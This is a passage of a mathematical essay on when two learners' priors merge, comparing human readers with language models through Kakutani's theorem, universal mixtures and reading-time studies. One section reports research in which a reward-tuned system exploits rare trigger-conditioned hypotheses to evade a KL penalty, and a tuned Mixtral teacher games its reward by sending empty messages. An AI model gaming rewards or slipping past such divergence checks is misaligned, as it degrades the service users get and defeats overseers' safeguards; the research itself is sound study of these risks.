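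Reading more text does not resolve such a disagreement. QuantEcon proves that if two priors are singular but both give every finite text a positive probability, the distance between their forecasts of the whole future equals one at every stage. Paula stays certain that the share of *yes* will converge to 0.50 and Quentin stays certain that it won't, even though their forecasts of the next word never differ by more than 0.01.

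The same reasoning applies to language models with fixed weights if we treat each whole document as one item. Suppose two transformers give slightly different probabilities to some documents, and each writes an endless series of independent documents. The affinity for one document is some ρ below one, so the affinity for n documents is ρⁿ, which goes to zero. The two models are therefore singular over the whole series, even though they are mutually dominated over a single document. The same is true of a model before and after a small update to its weights, unless the update leaves every document's probability unchanged.

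A difference in how often two writers use one rare word is also enough. If one uses it once per million words and the other twice per million, the affinity over one word of text is about 0.9999999. Over 100 million words it is about 0.0002, because one writer will have used the rare word roughly 100 times and the other roughly 200.

### How fast disagreement has to vanish

Paula's and Quentin's distributions over streams are singular because the two stay one percentage point apart at every position. In 1948 Shizuo Kakutani proved a theorem that also covers habits that change with the position in the text, as long as each word is still independent of the others. Let ρₘ be the affinity between their distributions for the mth word, and suppose that they agree at every position about which words are possible. Then the distributions over streams are mutually dominated if the product ρ₁ρ₂ρ₃… is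 above zero, and singular if it is zero. By the fact about infinite products used for tightness, the product is above zero exactly when the shortfalls 1 − ρₘ have a finite sum.

The proof uses the ratio Zₙ of Quentin's probability for the first n words to Paula's. Paula's average of √Zₙ is ρ₁ρ₂…ρₙ. If this product goes to zero, Paula is certain that Zₙ goes to zero. By the same argument with the roles swapped, Quentin is certain that Zₙ goes to infinity, so P and Q are singular. Suppose instead that the product has a positive limit. For any k > n, Paula's average of (√Zₖ − √Zₙ)² is 2(1 − ρₙ₊₁…ρₖ), which goes to zero as n grows. Zₙ therefore converges to a limit that accounts for all of Quentin's probability, so P dominates Q. Exchanging P and Q in this argument shows that Q also dominates P.

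QuantEcon illustrates the boundary with a stream of numbers instead of words. Paula draws each number from a bell curve with centre zero and standard deviation one. Quentin's curve for the mth number has the same standard deviation but centre μₘ. The affinity for the mth number is then exp(−μₘ²/8), so the outcome depends on whether the squares μₘ² have a finite sum.

If the mth gap is 2/√m, the gaps shrink towards zero, and the 400th is only 0.1. But their squares add up to 4(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite, so the distributions are singular. The affinity is 0.037 for the first 400 numbers and below 0.001 for the first million. If the mth gap is instead 2/m, the 400th is 0.005. The squares add up to 4(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is finite, so the distributions are mutually dominated, and the affinity never falls below 0.439. The distance between the two forecasts of everything still to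 come falls from 0.80 at the start to 0.08 after 100 numbers and 0.008 after 10,000. A constant gap gives singular distributions, as it does for the writers.

For words, if Paula writes *yes* with probability 0.5 and Quentin writes it with probability 0.5 + δₘ, the affinity falls short of 1 by about δₘ²/2. So the squares of the differences must again have a finite sum. Differences that shrink like 1/√m shrink slightly too slowly, but any power of 1/m above 0.5, even 0.51, is enough.

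Mutual domination can fail even when nobody could tell two writers apart on any text that people will actually read. Suppose δₘ = 0.01/√m, so that the writers start one percentage point apart and the gap shrinks toward zero. Their distributions over endless streams are singular. But after ten trillion words the total variation distance between their distributions over the text so far is still below 0.06, and it would take more than 10^6,000 words for the affinity to fall to one half. Kakutani's test depends on what happens in the endless tail, so it is a poor guide to how much two writers differ over any given library.

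### Learners whose forecasts depend on the text

Learners violate Kakutani's assumption of independence, because their forecasts depend on what they have read. In 1977 Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev extended his criterion to arbitrary random sequences in *On the question of absolute continuity and singularity of probability measures*. The extension keeps the same sum, but the affinity ρₙ now depends on the text, because it compares the two learners' forecasts of the next token after both have read the first n tokens.

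Huttegger and colleagues state the result for streams of two symbols and priors that give every finite text a positive probability:

Q ≪ P exactly when, with Q-probability one, Σₙ (1 − ρₙ) is finite.

Paula's prior dominates Quentin's exactly when Quentin is certain that the shortfalls will have a finite total. Mayer gives a version for mutual domination that allows more than two symbols and requires the total to be finite with probability one under both priors. *Countable state shifts and uniqueness of g-measures* uses the same kind of test and calls the running total the Hellinger process.

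The test gives the right answer for the sceptic and the optimist watching a coin. After n tosses, their forecasts of the next toss differ by 7/(9 + n). If the share of heads converges to a value strictly between zero and one, the shortfalls shrink like 1/n², so their sum is finite. Both learners are certain that this will happen, so their priors are mutually dominated.

After n tosses, the sceptic's forecast typically differs by about 0.48/√n from that of someone who knows the coin lands heads 65% of the time. The average shortfall is then about 1/(8n), and these terms add up to infinity, which confirms that the sceptic's prior does not dominate the true distribution. Two learners who see the same data share most of their errors, so the gap between them can close much faster than the gap between either of them and the truth. The test therefore allows a network and a person to be mutually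 dominated even if neither has a prior that covers the real source of text.

For dependent text, Kakutani's two outcomes are no longer the only possibilities. Suppose Paula and Quentin agree that the first word is *yes* or *no* with equal probability. After *yes*, both keep giving the two words equal probability. After *no*, Paula gives *yes* probability 0.50 at every later word and Quentin gives it 0.51. The total shortfall is zero for streams that begin with *yes* and infinite for those that begin with *no*, so whether the two priors merge depends on the first word. Neither prior dominates the other, but they aren't singular either.

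Huttegger and colleagues also use a stricter condition that is closer to how engineers measure language models. A model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. P dominates Q if the total extra loss Quentin expects Paula to have, compared with his own, over the first n tokens stays below some fixed number for every n. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it limits the total excess over an endless text, not only the average per token. In the example of the two writers, Quentin expects an excess of about 0.0002 per word (using natural logarithms). That would look like a perfect match on most charts of a model's loss, but it adds up to 20 over 100,000 words and grows without limit.

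A person and a network fail the test if any difference in their habits lasts. For example, if their forecasts for one common word stay one percentage point apart in one kind of sentence, and such sentences keep turning up, the total is infinite. Shared reading would have to remove every recurring difference of this kind fast enough to keep the total finite.

### Why the uniform distribution is dogmatic

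Someone who wants to rule nothing out can use a uniform distribution on a finite set, such as all texts of exactly 1,000 words made from *yes* and *no*. Miller and Sanchirico note that it dominates every other distribution on that set.

On streams, treating all texts of the same length as equally probable means tossing a fair coin for every word, as Paula does when she writes *yes* half the time. Miller and Sanchirico observe that this distribution, which seemed "open-minded" on the finite set, is "highly opinionated" on streams. It gives probability one to streams in which, in the long run, half of the words are *yes*, a quarter of adjacent pairs are *yes yes*, and every longer pattern has a corresponding share.

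With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform prior gives probability one to the token for *the* making up exactly 1/50,000 of the stream, the same share as every other token. Even a thousand pages of English leave its next-token forecast unchanged, because it makes every continuation equally probable after every text. By the test of Kabanov and colleagues, this prior dominates only sources whose next-token forecasts approach uniformity so fast that the shortfalls have a finite sum, which rules out any source that resembles English.

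A learner that spreads its belief evenly over all possible shares of *yes*, and not over texts, avoids this particular dogmatism.

Even the prior over shares gives probability zero to each exact share. Some exclusions of this kind are unavoidable. The share can't converge to both 0.50 and 0.51, so convergence to each number between zero and one is a separate event. At most 99 of these events can each have a probability above 1/100, and at most 999 can each have a probability above 1/1,000. Continuing in this way, we can list every share that has positive probability. There are too many numbers between zero and one to list, so every prior over streams must give probability zero to almost all of them, though a learner can choose where these zeros fall.

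### Sampling that leaves out unlikely tokens

So far, we have assumed that a model samples from the full distribution its softmax produces, but developers often cut off the unlikely tokens first. *Top-k sampling* keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales. *Nucleus sampling* keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.95, then sets the rest to zero and rescales. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, top-k sampling with k = 2 changes them to about 0.67, 0.33, 0 and 0. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 changes them to about 0.61, 0.31, 0.08 and 0.

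These zeros are exact, and they matter even for single documents, because any text that contains a token the sampler discarded at that position becomes impossible. The full model still dominates the truncated one on finite texts, because truncation makes no new texts possible, but not vice versa.

The effect of truncation builds up much faster than that of a difference between 0.50 and 0.51. Suppose truncation removes 5% of the probability at each step. Then the truncated model can produce only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of the 100-token texts that the full model generates, and the total variation distance between their distributions is about 0.994. Real truncation removes less when the model's probability is concentrated on a few tokens, so the figure for ordinary prose would depend on the text.

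Truncation can also undo the guarantee that documents end. The proof for transformers shows that the probability of the end-of-text token stays above a fixed number, but not that the token stays among the top k. Suppose a model is repeating a sentence and gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.001 at every step. Sampling from the full distribution would stop after 1,000 further tokens on average, if nothing else broke the repetition first. If top-k sampling removes that token and every other token that would break the pattern, the sentence repeats forever. Du and colleagues mention nucleus sampling as a case where a definition that allows endless texts is useful.

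Truncation is a problem for Johnston's proposal because it makes a model's writing differ from its forecasts. Training normally uses the full softmax, so the learner's prior has none of the zeros that truncation creates, and truncation does not affect whether that prior and a person's are mutually dominated. But Johnston assumed that the generator samples from its own distribution. A person whose expectations matched the full model's perfectly would expect unlikely words at the full model's rate, and the truncated sampler would leave many of them out. To rely on merging, the person would need text sampled from the full distribution, or would have to allow for truncation when predicting the sampler's output.

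## Can a prior be made wide enough to cover any human learner?

If positive probabilities for finite texts are not enough, the obvious repair is to widen the prior until it dominates whatever a person might expect. The usual tool is a mixture. Someone writes a list of distributions Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on, gives each a positive weight so that the weights add up to one, and uses the weighted average as the prior:

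M(E) = w₁Q₁(E) + w₂Q₂(E) + w₃Q₃(E) + …

No term in this sum can be negative, so if M gives an event probability zero, every distribution on the list does too. M therefore dominates every distribution on the list. The lenient reader who allowed for *Qatar* built her prior this way from two distributions, and the method also works for an infinite list. It fails when there are too many candidates for even an infinite list to include them all.

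### Too many learners for any list

No prior, whether or not it is a mixture, can cover every conceivable learner. There could be one learner for each number θ between zero and one, all learning grammar, facts and style in the same way, but each certain that the share of sentences containing *whale* will converge to its own θ. Any two of these learners are singular. A prior that dominated them all would have to give every one of these exact shares a positive probability, which is impossible, as it was for the shares of *yes*. People might still form a smaller class that a prior could cover.

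In 1996, Miller and Sanchirico described a prior as a tree with a forecast at every branching point, and asked why two trees filled in at random should ever come to look alike. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997) proved that two such trees won't come to look alike.

Their theorem draws two people independently from a population of priors, all of which give every finite text a positive probability. Follow one endless text through everybody's tree. At each point, the members of the population give various probabilities to the token that comes next. Miller and Sanchirico assume that almost everyone in the population is certain to see a text on which at least one of these conditions holds:

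- The forecasts do not bunch together. However far one reads, there are later points where no narrow range of values contains more than a small share of the population.
- Forecasts at distant points in the text are nearly independent of each other, and their variance across the population does not go to zero.

Then, with probability one, the two people's priors are mutually singular, and both people assign probability zero to their next-token forecasts ever converging. So even weak merging, which requires agreement only about the next step, fails. A companion result fixes one prior as the true source of the text and shows that a randomly drawn person has no chance of learning it.

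In one population that meets the bunching condition, each person is sure that a coin has a particular bias, and the biases are spread evenly between zero and one. The chance of drawing two people with the same bias is zero. In one population that meets the independence condition, a separate fair coin flip sets each person's forecast to 1/3 or 2/3 at every branching point of their tree. Two people from this population will differ by 1/3 at about half of the points they reach, forever.

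Real people may not resemble either population. In a population of coin-watchers like the sceptic and the optimist, people start with different beliefs about the bias, but after enough tosses all their forecasts lie close to the observed share of heads. The variance of their forecasts shrinks towards zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and they do merge. Miller and Sanchirico objected that domination nearly assumes convergence, but their own conditions nearly rule it out, since they require forecasts to stay scattered however much people read. Still, the theorem makes it hard to treat agreement as the normal case. A person and a network will merge only if something about the way they learn makes them alike.

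### A grain of truth

In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer, the economists who applied the merging theorem to repeated games, used a condition that is easier to picture than domination. Paula's prior contains a grain of truth about Quentin's if it is a mixture that gives his prior some fixed weight w above zero:

P = wQ + (1 − w)R

Here R can be any distribution. Paula then gives every event at least w times the probability Quentin gives it, which is more than domination requires. The sceptic and the optimist are mutually dominated, but neither prior contains a grain of truth about the other. For a coin that lands heads once in a thousand tosses, the sceptic's density is about 10²¹ times the optimist's, and the ratio grows without limit as the bias approaches zero.

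Hutter (2009) points out in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* that a mixture's list may contain any distributions. The sources need not be independent or stable over time, and the data need not reveal which source is the true one. The mixture will merge with whichever distribution on the list produces the text.

To see why, suppose every distribution on the list is certain of one particular stream of *yes* and *no*, and the learner always predicts whichever word has more of the remaining weight behind it. Each mistake rules out at least half of that weight. The true stream never loses its weight w, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. If the weights fall off like 1/i² and the true stream is the millionth on the list, that means at most 40 mistakes. A learner who always follows the first entry not yet ruled out could make 999,999. Hutter proves that a more general version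 of this second learner also merges eventually. That version predicts with one hypothesis at a time, choosing the one that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data.

The hard part is choosing the list. Miller and Sanchirico's objection, that most of the learning is already done in making this choice, applies here too, and Hutter calls countability the "severest restriction" of his result. He replies that nearly every interesting family of models contains a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every member, such as the coins whose bias a program can calculate. A model can be close to another without dominating it, since coins with biases of 0.5 and 0.5000000001 are singular over infinitely many tosses. But mistaking one for the other adds only about 0.0000002 nats to the loss over ten trillion tosses, where a nat is the unit of loss for natural logarithms.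 For any text that people will read, a close enough model on the list would do.

### Solomonoff's universal mixture

The most ambitious list contains every distribution that a computer program can define, an idea Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The list is countable because every program is a finite string of symbols. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a weighting in which a distribution whose program is L bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count for more. Equivalently, the probability of a text is the chance that a universal computer, which can run any program, produces output beginning with that text when fed random bits. Some programs stall before producing a next token, so the mixture's next-token probabilities may add up to less than one. Rescaling them only raises them, so the bound below still holds.

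Let Quentin be the human learner, and suppose he is computable, meaning that some program could calculate his next-token probabilities after any text to any accuracy. Then he is on the list with some weight w, and the universal mixture M contains a grain of truth about him, even if nobody knows which program describes him. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use a similar list of models of an agent's environment, and consider it large enough that assuming it contains the true one is "innocuous". Whether people are exactly computable is an open question, but if Quentin is not, a close computable approximation of him would again be nearly as good.

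The weight also limits how much M and Quentin can disagree. For every text, M gives at least w times the probability that Quentin does, so

ln [Q(x₁, …, xₙ) / M(x₁, …, xₙ)] ≤ ln(1/w)

The average of the left side, over texts drawn from Quentin's prior, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of M from Q on the first n tokens. It measures how much extra loss Quentin expects M to have compared with himself. Both probabilities are products of next-token forecasts, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per token. The average of the term for token t is E[KLₜ], the divergence Quentin expects between the two forecasts of that token. The bound holds for every n, so it also holds for the endless stream:

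E[KL₁] + E[KL₂] + E[KL₃] + … ≤ ln(1/w)

Suppose it takes 8 million bits, or one megabyte, to describe Quentin as a learner. His weight is then 2 to the power of minus 8 million, and the cap is 8,000,000 × 0.693, or about 5.5 million nats. By Pinsker's inequality, two next-token forecasts separated by a total variation distance of d have a divergence of at least 2d², so a gap of 0.01 adds at least 0.0002 nats to the total. Quentin must therefore expect a gap of 0.01 or more at no more than about 28 billion tokens.

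| Bits needed to describe the learner | Cap on total divergence | Most tokens with a gap of 0.01 or more | Most tokens with a gap of 0.1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 thousand | 5,500 nats | 28 million | 280 thousand |
| 8 million | 5.5 million nats | 28 billion | 280 million |
| 6 billion | 4.2 billion nats | 21 trillion | 210 billion |

The last row uses the approximate size of the human genome, three billion letters at two bits each. This is only a rough guide to how many bits it might take to describe an infant's learning, because a genome has no effect without a body to read it.

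Twenty-eight billion tokens is a small number for a model that reads trillions. Over ten trillion tokens, a total of 5.5 million nats corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.0005. For Quentin, 28 billion tokens is several lifetimes of reading. The bound allows gaps to last that long but doesn't imply that they will.

The cap is also much weaker for longer forecasts. For forecasts of the next h tokens, it is h times as large, because each token's divergence counts in up to h overlapping forecasts. Gaps of 0.01 in forecasts of the next thousand tokens could therefore occur at up to 28 trillion positions. For forecasts of the entire future, Hutter shows that no bound can depend on the weight alone, because the list may contain sources that differ only after a very late switch, as in the earlier example of a switch from English to Latin.

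All these averages assume that text comes from Quentin's prior. If real text comes from some other computable source, M still gives that source some prior weight, so it will learn to predict it. Quentin may not, since his prior may have ruled it out. M would then predict better than he does and would keep disagreeing with him. Widening M's prior would not fix this, because the disagreement comes from Quentin's prior being too narrow.

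### No computer can run the mixture

To calculate M exactly, a computer would have to determine which programs will eventually produce another token and which will run forever, which no program can do in general. A computer could estimate M by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those whose output matches the text. The estimate would approach the right value, but nobody could tell how close it was.

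A diagonal argument shows that any computable substitute fails to dominate some computable learner. Suppose P is a learner that a computer can run, and the text consists of *yes* and *no*. Another program can compute P's forecast at each step and print the word to which P gives the lower probability, producing a stream s. P gives each word of s a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first n words at most 2⁻ⁿ and the whole stream zero. A learner that is certain of s is also computable, and P does not dominate it. Reading more of s never raises P's probability for the correct next word above 1/2.

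The stream s is constructed to make P fail, and a human learner is unlikely to resemble it. The program that prints s also needs more computing time than P, because it has to run P first. A computable mixture can therefore dominate every learner that works within a fixed time limit, provided the mixture itself may take longer. Human brains have limits too, so such a mixture might cover human learners, but it would contain too many programs to run in practice. Including every program of up to 8 million bits would mean running more than 10^2,400,000 of them.

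A network might acquire some of this breadth without running through a list. Cohen and colleagues report that Jordi Grau-Moya and co-authors trained a neural network in 2024 to learn a preference for short programs, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that neural networks generalise well because they approximate such a preference anyway. Even if he's right, a network that runs on a computer is a computable learner, so the diagonal argument applies to it. We also can't tell from a general preference for short programs which events a network's prior gives probability zero, and domination depends on those events.

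The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer. A program for one machine will run on another with a translator added, and a translator of c bits can lower a weight by a factor of at most 2ᶜ, so any two universal mixtures dominate each other. A translator of one million bits would add about 690,000 nats to the cap. But Quentin's program could be one bit long on one universal machine and a trillion bits long on another, so the figure of 8 million bits depends on the machine as well as on Quentin. Choosing a machine on which human-like learners have short programs would mean building knowledge of people into the prior, which is a separate proposal.

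For a system that acts as well as predicts, a bad choice of machine can do permanent damage. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that an unlucky or malicious choice of prior can make AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent that plans its actions using the universal mixture, misbehave drastically. An agent that starts nearly certain that any change of routine leads to disaster will never try one, so it will never collect the evidence that would correct it. A pure predictor avoids this trap because it reads the same text whatever it believes.

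### When the model's prior is broader than the person's

Johnston's condition requires domination in both directions, which the universal mixture M and a computable person can't satisfy. The diagonal argument works with Quentin in place of P. He is on the list because we assume he is computable, and the same assumption means that a program can always print the word he considers less likely. Quentin gives the resulting stream probability zero, but M gives it positive probability because that program is also on the list. So Quentin does not dominate M.

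Quentin is still certain that his forecasts and M's will merge. But M gives some positive probability to things he has ruled out, and Cohen and colleagues argue that this becomes dangerous when somebody tunes the model for a purpose. They consider reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn a numerical reward. Rewards are usually imperfect, so developers often start from a base model that imitates people and penalise the tuned system for moving too far from it, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the base model from the tuned one. This penalty would protect people well if the base model were a trusted person, but Cohen and colleagues ask what happens when it is only a very good Bayesian imitation of one.

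Small divergences do not add up the way distances do. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, while the base model takes it with probability 0.005 because its training data was not enough to rule it out. The person's divergence from the base model is about 0.005 nats. A tuned system that also takes the action with probability 0.005 has zero divergence from the base model, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes does something the person never would.

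The main theorem shows how a reward-seeking system could exploit this. Any program on the list can be given an extra rule to behave as before until a certain event, such as the first conversation dated 2031, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Until that event, the new program makes the same predictions as the old one, so no earlier data can distinguish them. The rule adds a fixed number of bits, which specify the event, the reward, the search for a rewarding policy and a number that the search needs. If the rule takes 30 bits, programs that will switch to seeking reward hold at least about a billionth of the mixture's weight.

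Someone who sampled from the mixture would almost never see the switch, because its probability is a billionth. But a tuned system can select the switch and follow it with certainty, for a total penalty of 30 × 0.693, or about 21 nats, over the rest of its existence. Spread over a thousand tokens, that is 0.02 nats per token, which looks like close imitation.

More training data would help only if no simple events were still to happen for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event yet to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is compatible with merging, because the weight behind the switch still goes to zero, though extremely slowly, as the remaining events become more complex.

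To look for something similar in a real model, they used Mixtral, a language model from the company Mistral. One copy played a student, and a tuned version played a teacher, rewarded according to how positive a separate program rated the student's replies. The tuned teacher could diverge from the original Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens. It learned to send empty messages, which tended to bring empty replies that scored as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few messages, and continuing the silence after that added very little. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies.

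GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7% of direct comparisons, and better than the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7%. Longer conversations with the same total budget did not weaken the effect. Empty messages were about as frequent as before for the 10-nat teacher and more frequent for the 20-nat teacher.

Cohen and colleagues note that 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and think it implausible that so large a share of real teaching conversations would consist of persistent silence. If they are right, the tuned teacher was much further from human teachers than from the model that imitates them. However, they did not count such conversations in Mixtral's training data, which may include badly formatted transcripts with blank turns. The experiment also does not test the theory's claim that high-reward behaviour is simple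 *because* it is optimal, since silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that both the model and the tuning were too weak to test the theorem directly. The result is good evidence that a modest budget allows large changes in behaviour, and weaker evidence that Mixtral shares the universal mixture's breadth.

Their remedy is to make the imitator narrower than the person. It keeps a set of the most probable hypotheses and gives each token the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If the set contains the true description of the person, the imitator never gives a token more probability than the person does, so the person's distribution now dominates the imitator's. An action that the person would never take then gets probability zero, and a limit on divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person.

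The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking a human for help. The cube of that probability, summed over all time, is finite, so requests must become rare, though this could take a very long time. To keep the true hypothesis in the set with high probability, the threshold for including a hypothesis must be below the true one's initial weight. For the learner of 8 million bits, a threshold that low would admit nearly every hypothesis at first, and the imitator would presumably ask for help almost all the time. Cohen and colleagues describe the method as intractable and don't know how to approximate it well.

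Cohen and Hutter, two members of the same team, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced systems which learn by imitation would probably not cause human extinction, and they rebut six arguments to the contrary. This is consistent with the 2024 theorem, which depends on a reward-seeking system searching out the unlikely parts of the mixture. But Johnston's would-be millionaire wants a generator tuned to produce results, so the less reassuring theorem applies to him.

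### Learners who must predict each other

So far, Quentin and the model have read a stream that neither of them writes. Once he answers the model and the model learns from his answers, each one's text depends on a prediction of what the other will write. A prior that covers Quentin must then cover a learner who is predicting the model.

Game theorists have studied this problem since Kalai and Lehrer posed it. Each player has a list of strategies that the opponent might follow, and chooses the best reply to a mixture over that list. For the beliefs to be consistent, the best replies must also be on the lists. Miller and Sanchirico cite John Nachbar's proof that a given countable list is not guaranteed to include them.

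A prior can leave out the strategy that another learner actually uses. Suppose Paula and Quentin repeatedly show heads or tails. Paula wins if the coins match, and Quentin wins if they differ. Each believes that the other will always show heads or always show tails. If both show heads first, Paula concludes that Quentin always shows heads, so she shows heads again. Quentin concludes the same about Paula, so he switches to tails. Paula has now seen something she gave probability zero, because her prior didn't include Quentin's actual strategy, which was to learn and respond. Adding that strategy to the prior changes the best reply, and the prior may not include the new reply. Even including all computable strategies doesn't solve the problem, because the universal mixture over them is not computable, and the best reply to it need not be either.

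Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, report that only small lists were known to work before 2016. One trivial solution gives each player a single strategy, chosen so that neither can gain by changing, but then neither has anything to learn. In 2016 Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein found a large class that works, using a device called a reflective oracle.

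A reflective oracle answers questions about how programs will behave, including programs that consult the oracle. Such questions normally lead to contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will print 1 with probability greater than one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. The oracle avoids this contradiction, which drives the diagonal argument, by answering at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold. If it answers yes half of the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, and both answers are allowed.

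Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to every reasonable prior over the class. Players who use this class in a known repeated game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. In unknown games, the players instead use Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting as if it were true. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say the 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and that their new paper does.

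The strategies in this class are limit-computable, meaning that a computer can produce a series of approximations that converge to them but cannot determine how close any particular approximation is. The players must also all use the same oracle, which is a more serious limitation for people and language models. The oracle selects one consistent set of expectations that the players have of one another, and there may be many such sets. Players who share a design could have the same oracle built in, but no one has suggested how a person and a language model would come to share one.

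*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else. Such an agent's prior covers whole universes, each containing the agent and everyone it meets. The agents can form consistent predictions of one another, and the mixture again favours short descriptions. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two different agents, because the description of one similar agent can reuse much of the other's program. The agent therefore starts out expecting others to resemble it, and treats its own choices as evidence about theirs. Two identical copies could use this to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would defect under standard game theory. For a network predicting a person, the same starting assumption would help only to the extent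 that the two learn alike. The network would have to learn any differences from data.

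## Do people and language models rule out the same things?

Nobody chose an infant's prior, and engineers choose a network's design and learning rule based on what works, without calculating which events end up with probability zero. Researchers therefore have to infer whether people and models rule out the same things by looking at how both respond to text. They have compared the two in many ways since 2022, but the comparisons reveal much more about disagreement than about domination.

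### What a finite record can show

Suppose a laboratory has recorded Paula's and Quentin's forecasts of the next token after every possible text of up to a trillion tokens, and all the forecasts are positive. Their priors could still be either mutually dominated or singular. If their forecasts are identical from then on, the ratio of their probabilities for a stream stops changing, so the priors are mutually dominated. If their forecasts instead differ by one percentage point at every later token, the priors are singular.

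A trend in the record helps only if we assume it continues in a particular way. The test of Kabanov and colleagues depends on whether the shortfalls in affinity between next-token forecasts have a finite sum. The sum is finite if the shortfall after n tokens is 1/n^1.01, but infinite if it is 1/n^0.99. Even after a trillion tokens, these shortfalls differ by a factor of only 1.7.

Exact zeros are an exception, because if one learner gives a finite text probability zero and the other doesn't, their priors are not mutually dominated. But sampling can't establish a zero, since a text missing from a million samples may have a probability of one in a trillion. We would have to find the zero in the mechanism, as we can with truncated sampling. Proving domination also requires knowing how both learners work, as we do for the sceptic and the optimist, whose densities are known.

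This limits an argument Johnston made in 2023. He rejected the hope that any network loosely inspired by the brain, with a learning rule that gives good results, would be close enough to a brain for their opinions to merge. His reason was that language models predicted the next word much better than people, yet were worse than skilled writers at producing long, correct texts. He was right that opinions had not merged. But learners with mutually dominated priors can disagree for any finite time, and these people and models hadn't read the same text. The disagreement he observed in 2023 is therefore compatible with their ruling out exactly the same things.

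We can still use measurements to find how large a disagreement is and sometimes what causes it. The cause matters more than the size for domination, because only some causes would disappear if both learners kept reading the same text.

### Predicting the next word

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) measured the gap in prediction that Johnston had in mind. They asked 60 people to guess each token in random passages of web text before seeing it. People got 29% of 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, got 56% right on the same data, and a model more than a thousand times smaller beat every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

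The gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. They could not tell whether this was because tokens had confused people, who are not used to thinking in them, or because the filter removed rare names, which models know better.

A single best guess reveals little about the rest of someone's distribution, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They showed 54 people a passage with two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by the small model GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be right. From 1,640 answers, they estimated that people's loss was higher than GPT-2's. The estimate assumes that all participants share one distribution, and some participants found the scoring hard to understand. Participants also had to choose from eleven values from 1% to 99%, so the experiment could not have distinguished a token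 they thought impossible from one they thought very unlikely.

Shlegeris and colleagues also explain why a model can predict text better than people and still write worse. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to give the right probability to every possible continuation, including ones that differ in ways no reader would care about. The quality of a model's long texts is therefore weak evidence of how well its distribution matches a person's.

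Later evidence comes from reading speed. People read predictable words faster, so the time they spend on a word is a rough measure of how much they expected it. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews studies that compare reading times with models' probabilities. In the earlier studies, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. From around 2022, with larger models and more training data, models that predicted text better matched reading times worse. Oh and Linzen reproduce both trends in two datasets, one from people who pressed a key to reveal each word and one from eye-tracking of people reading newspaper editorials.

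They attribute the reversal partly to training data and to how well models remember it. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3's training data contained as many as 15 trillion. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model gives *Tupelo* a high probability, but many readers would find several cities plausible. Oh and Schuler had earlier found that models matched reading times best after about two billion training tokens.

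The other cause is short-term memory. A transformer has exact access to every earlier word in its context window, while a reader forgets. When a long passage appears twice, models give the repeated words probabilities near one, but people predict them less accurately. Oh and Linzen call the evidence for both explanations "observational and preliminary" because most of the studies used ordinary texts and did not systematically vary the demands on memory.

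Missing facts don't prevent merging, because a reader can learn them from the text. Forgetting can prevent it, because it is part of how a person learns and therefore part of the person's prior. Suppose that whenever a passage repeats, a model gives each correct word a probability of 0.99 and a reader gives it 0.5. The affinity between their forecasts is then at most √(0.99 × 0.5) + √(0.01 × 0.5), or about 0.77. Each repeated word adds at least 0.22 to the total shortfall from 1, so if the repetitions continue forever, the total is infinite and neither prior dominates the other.

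This is an inference from Kabanov and colleagues' test, and Oh and Linzen do not draw it. It holds only if the gap lasts forever, which no reading study could establish. But it is a more serious worry for Johnston's proposal than the difference in accuracy, because shared reading would not obviously remove it.

### Languages that people supposedly cannot learn

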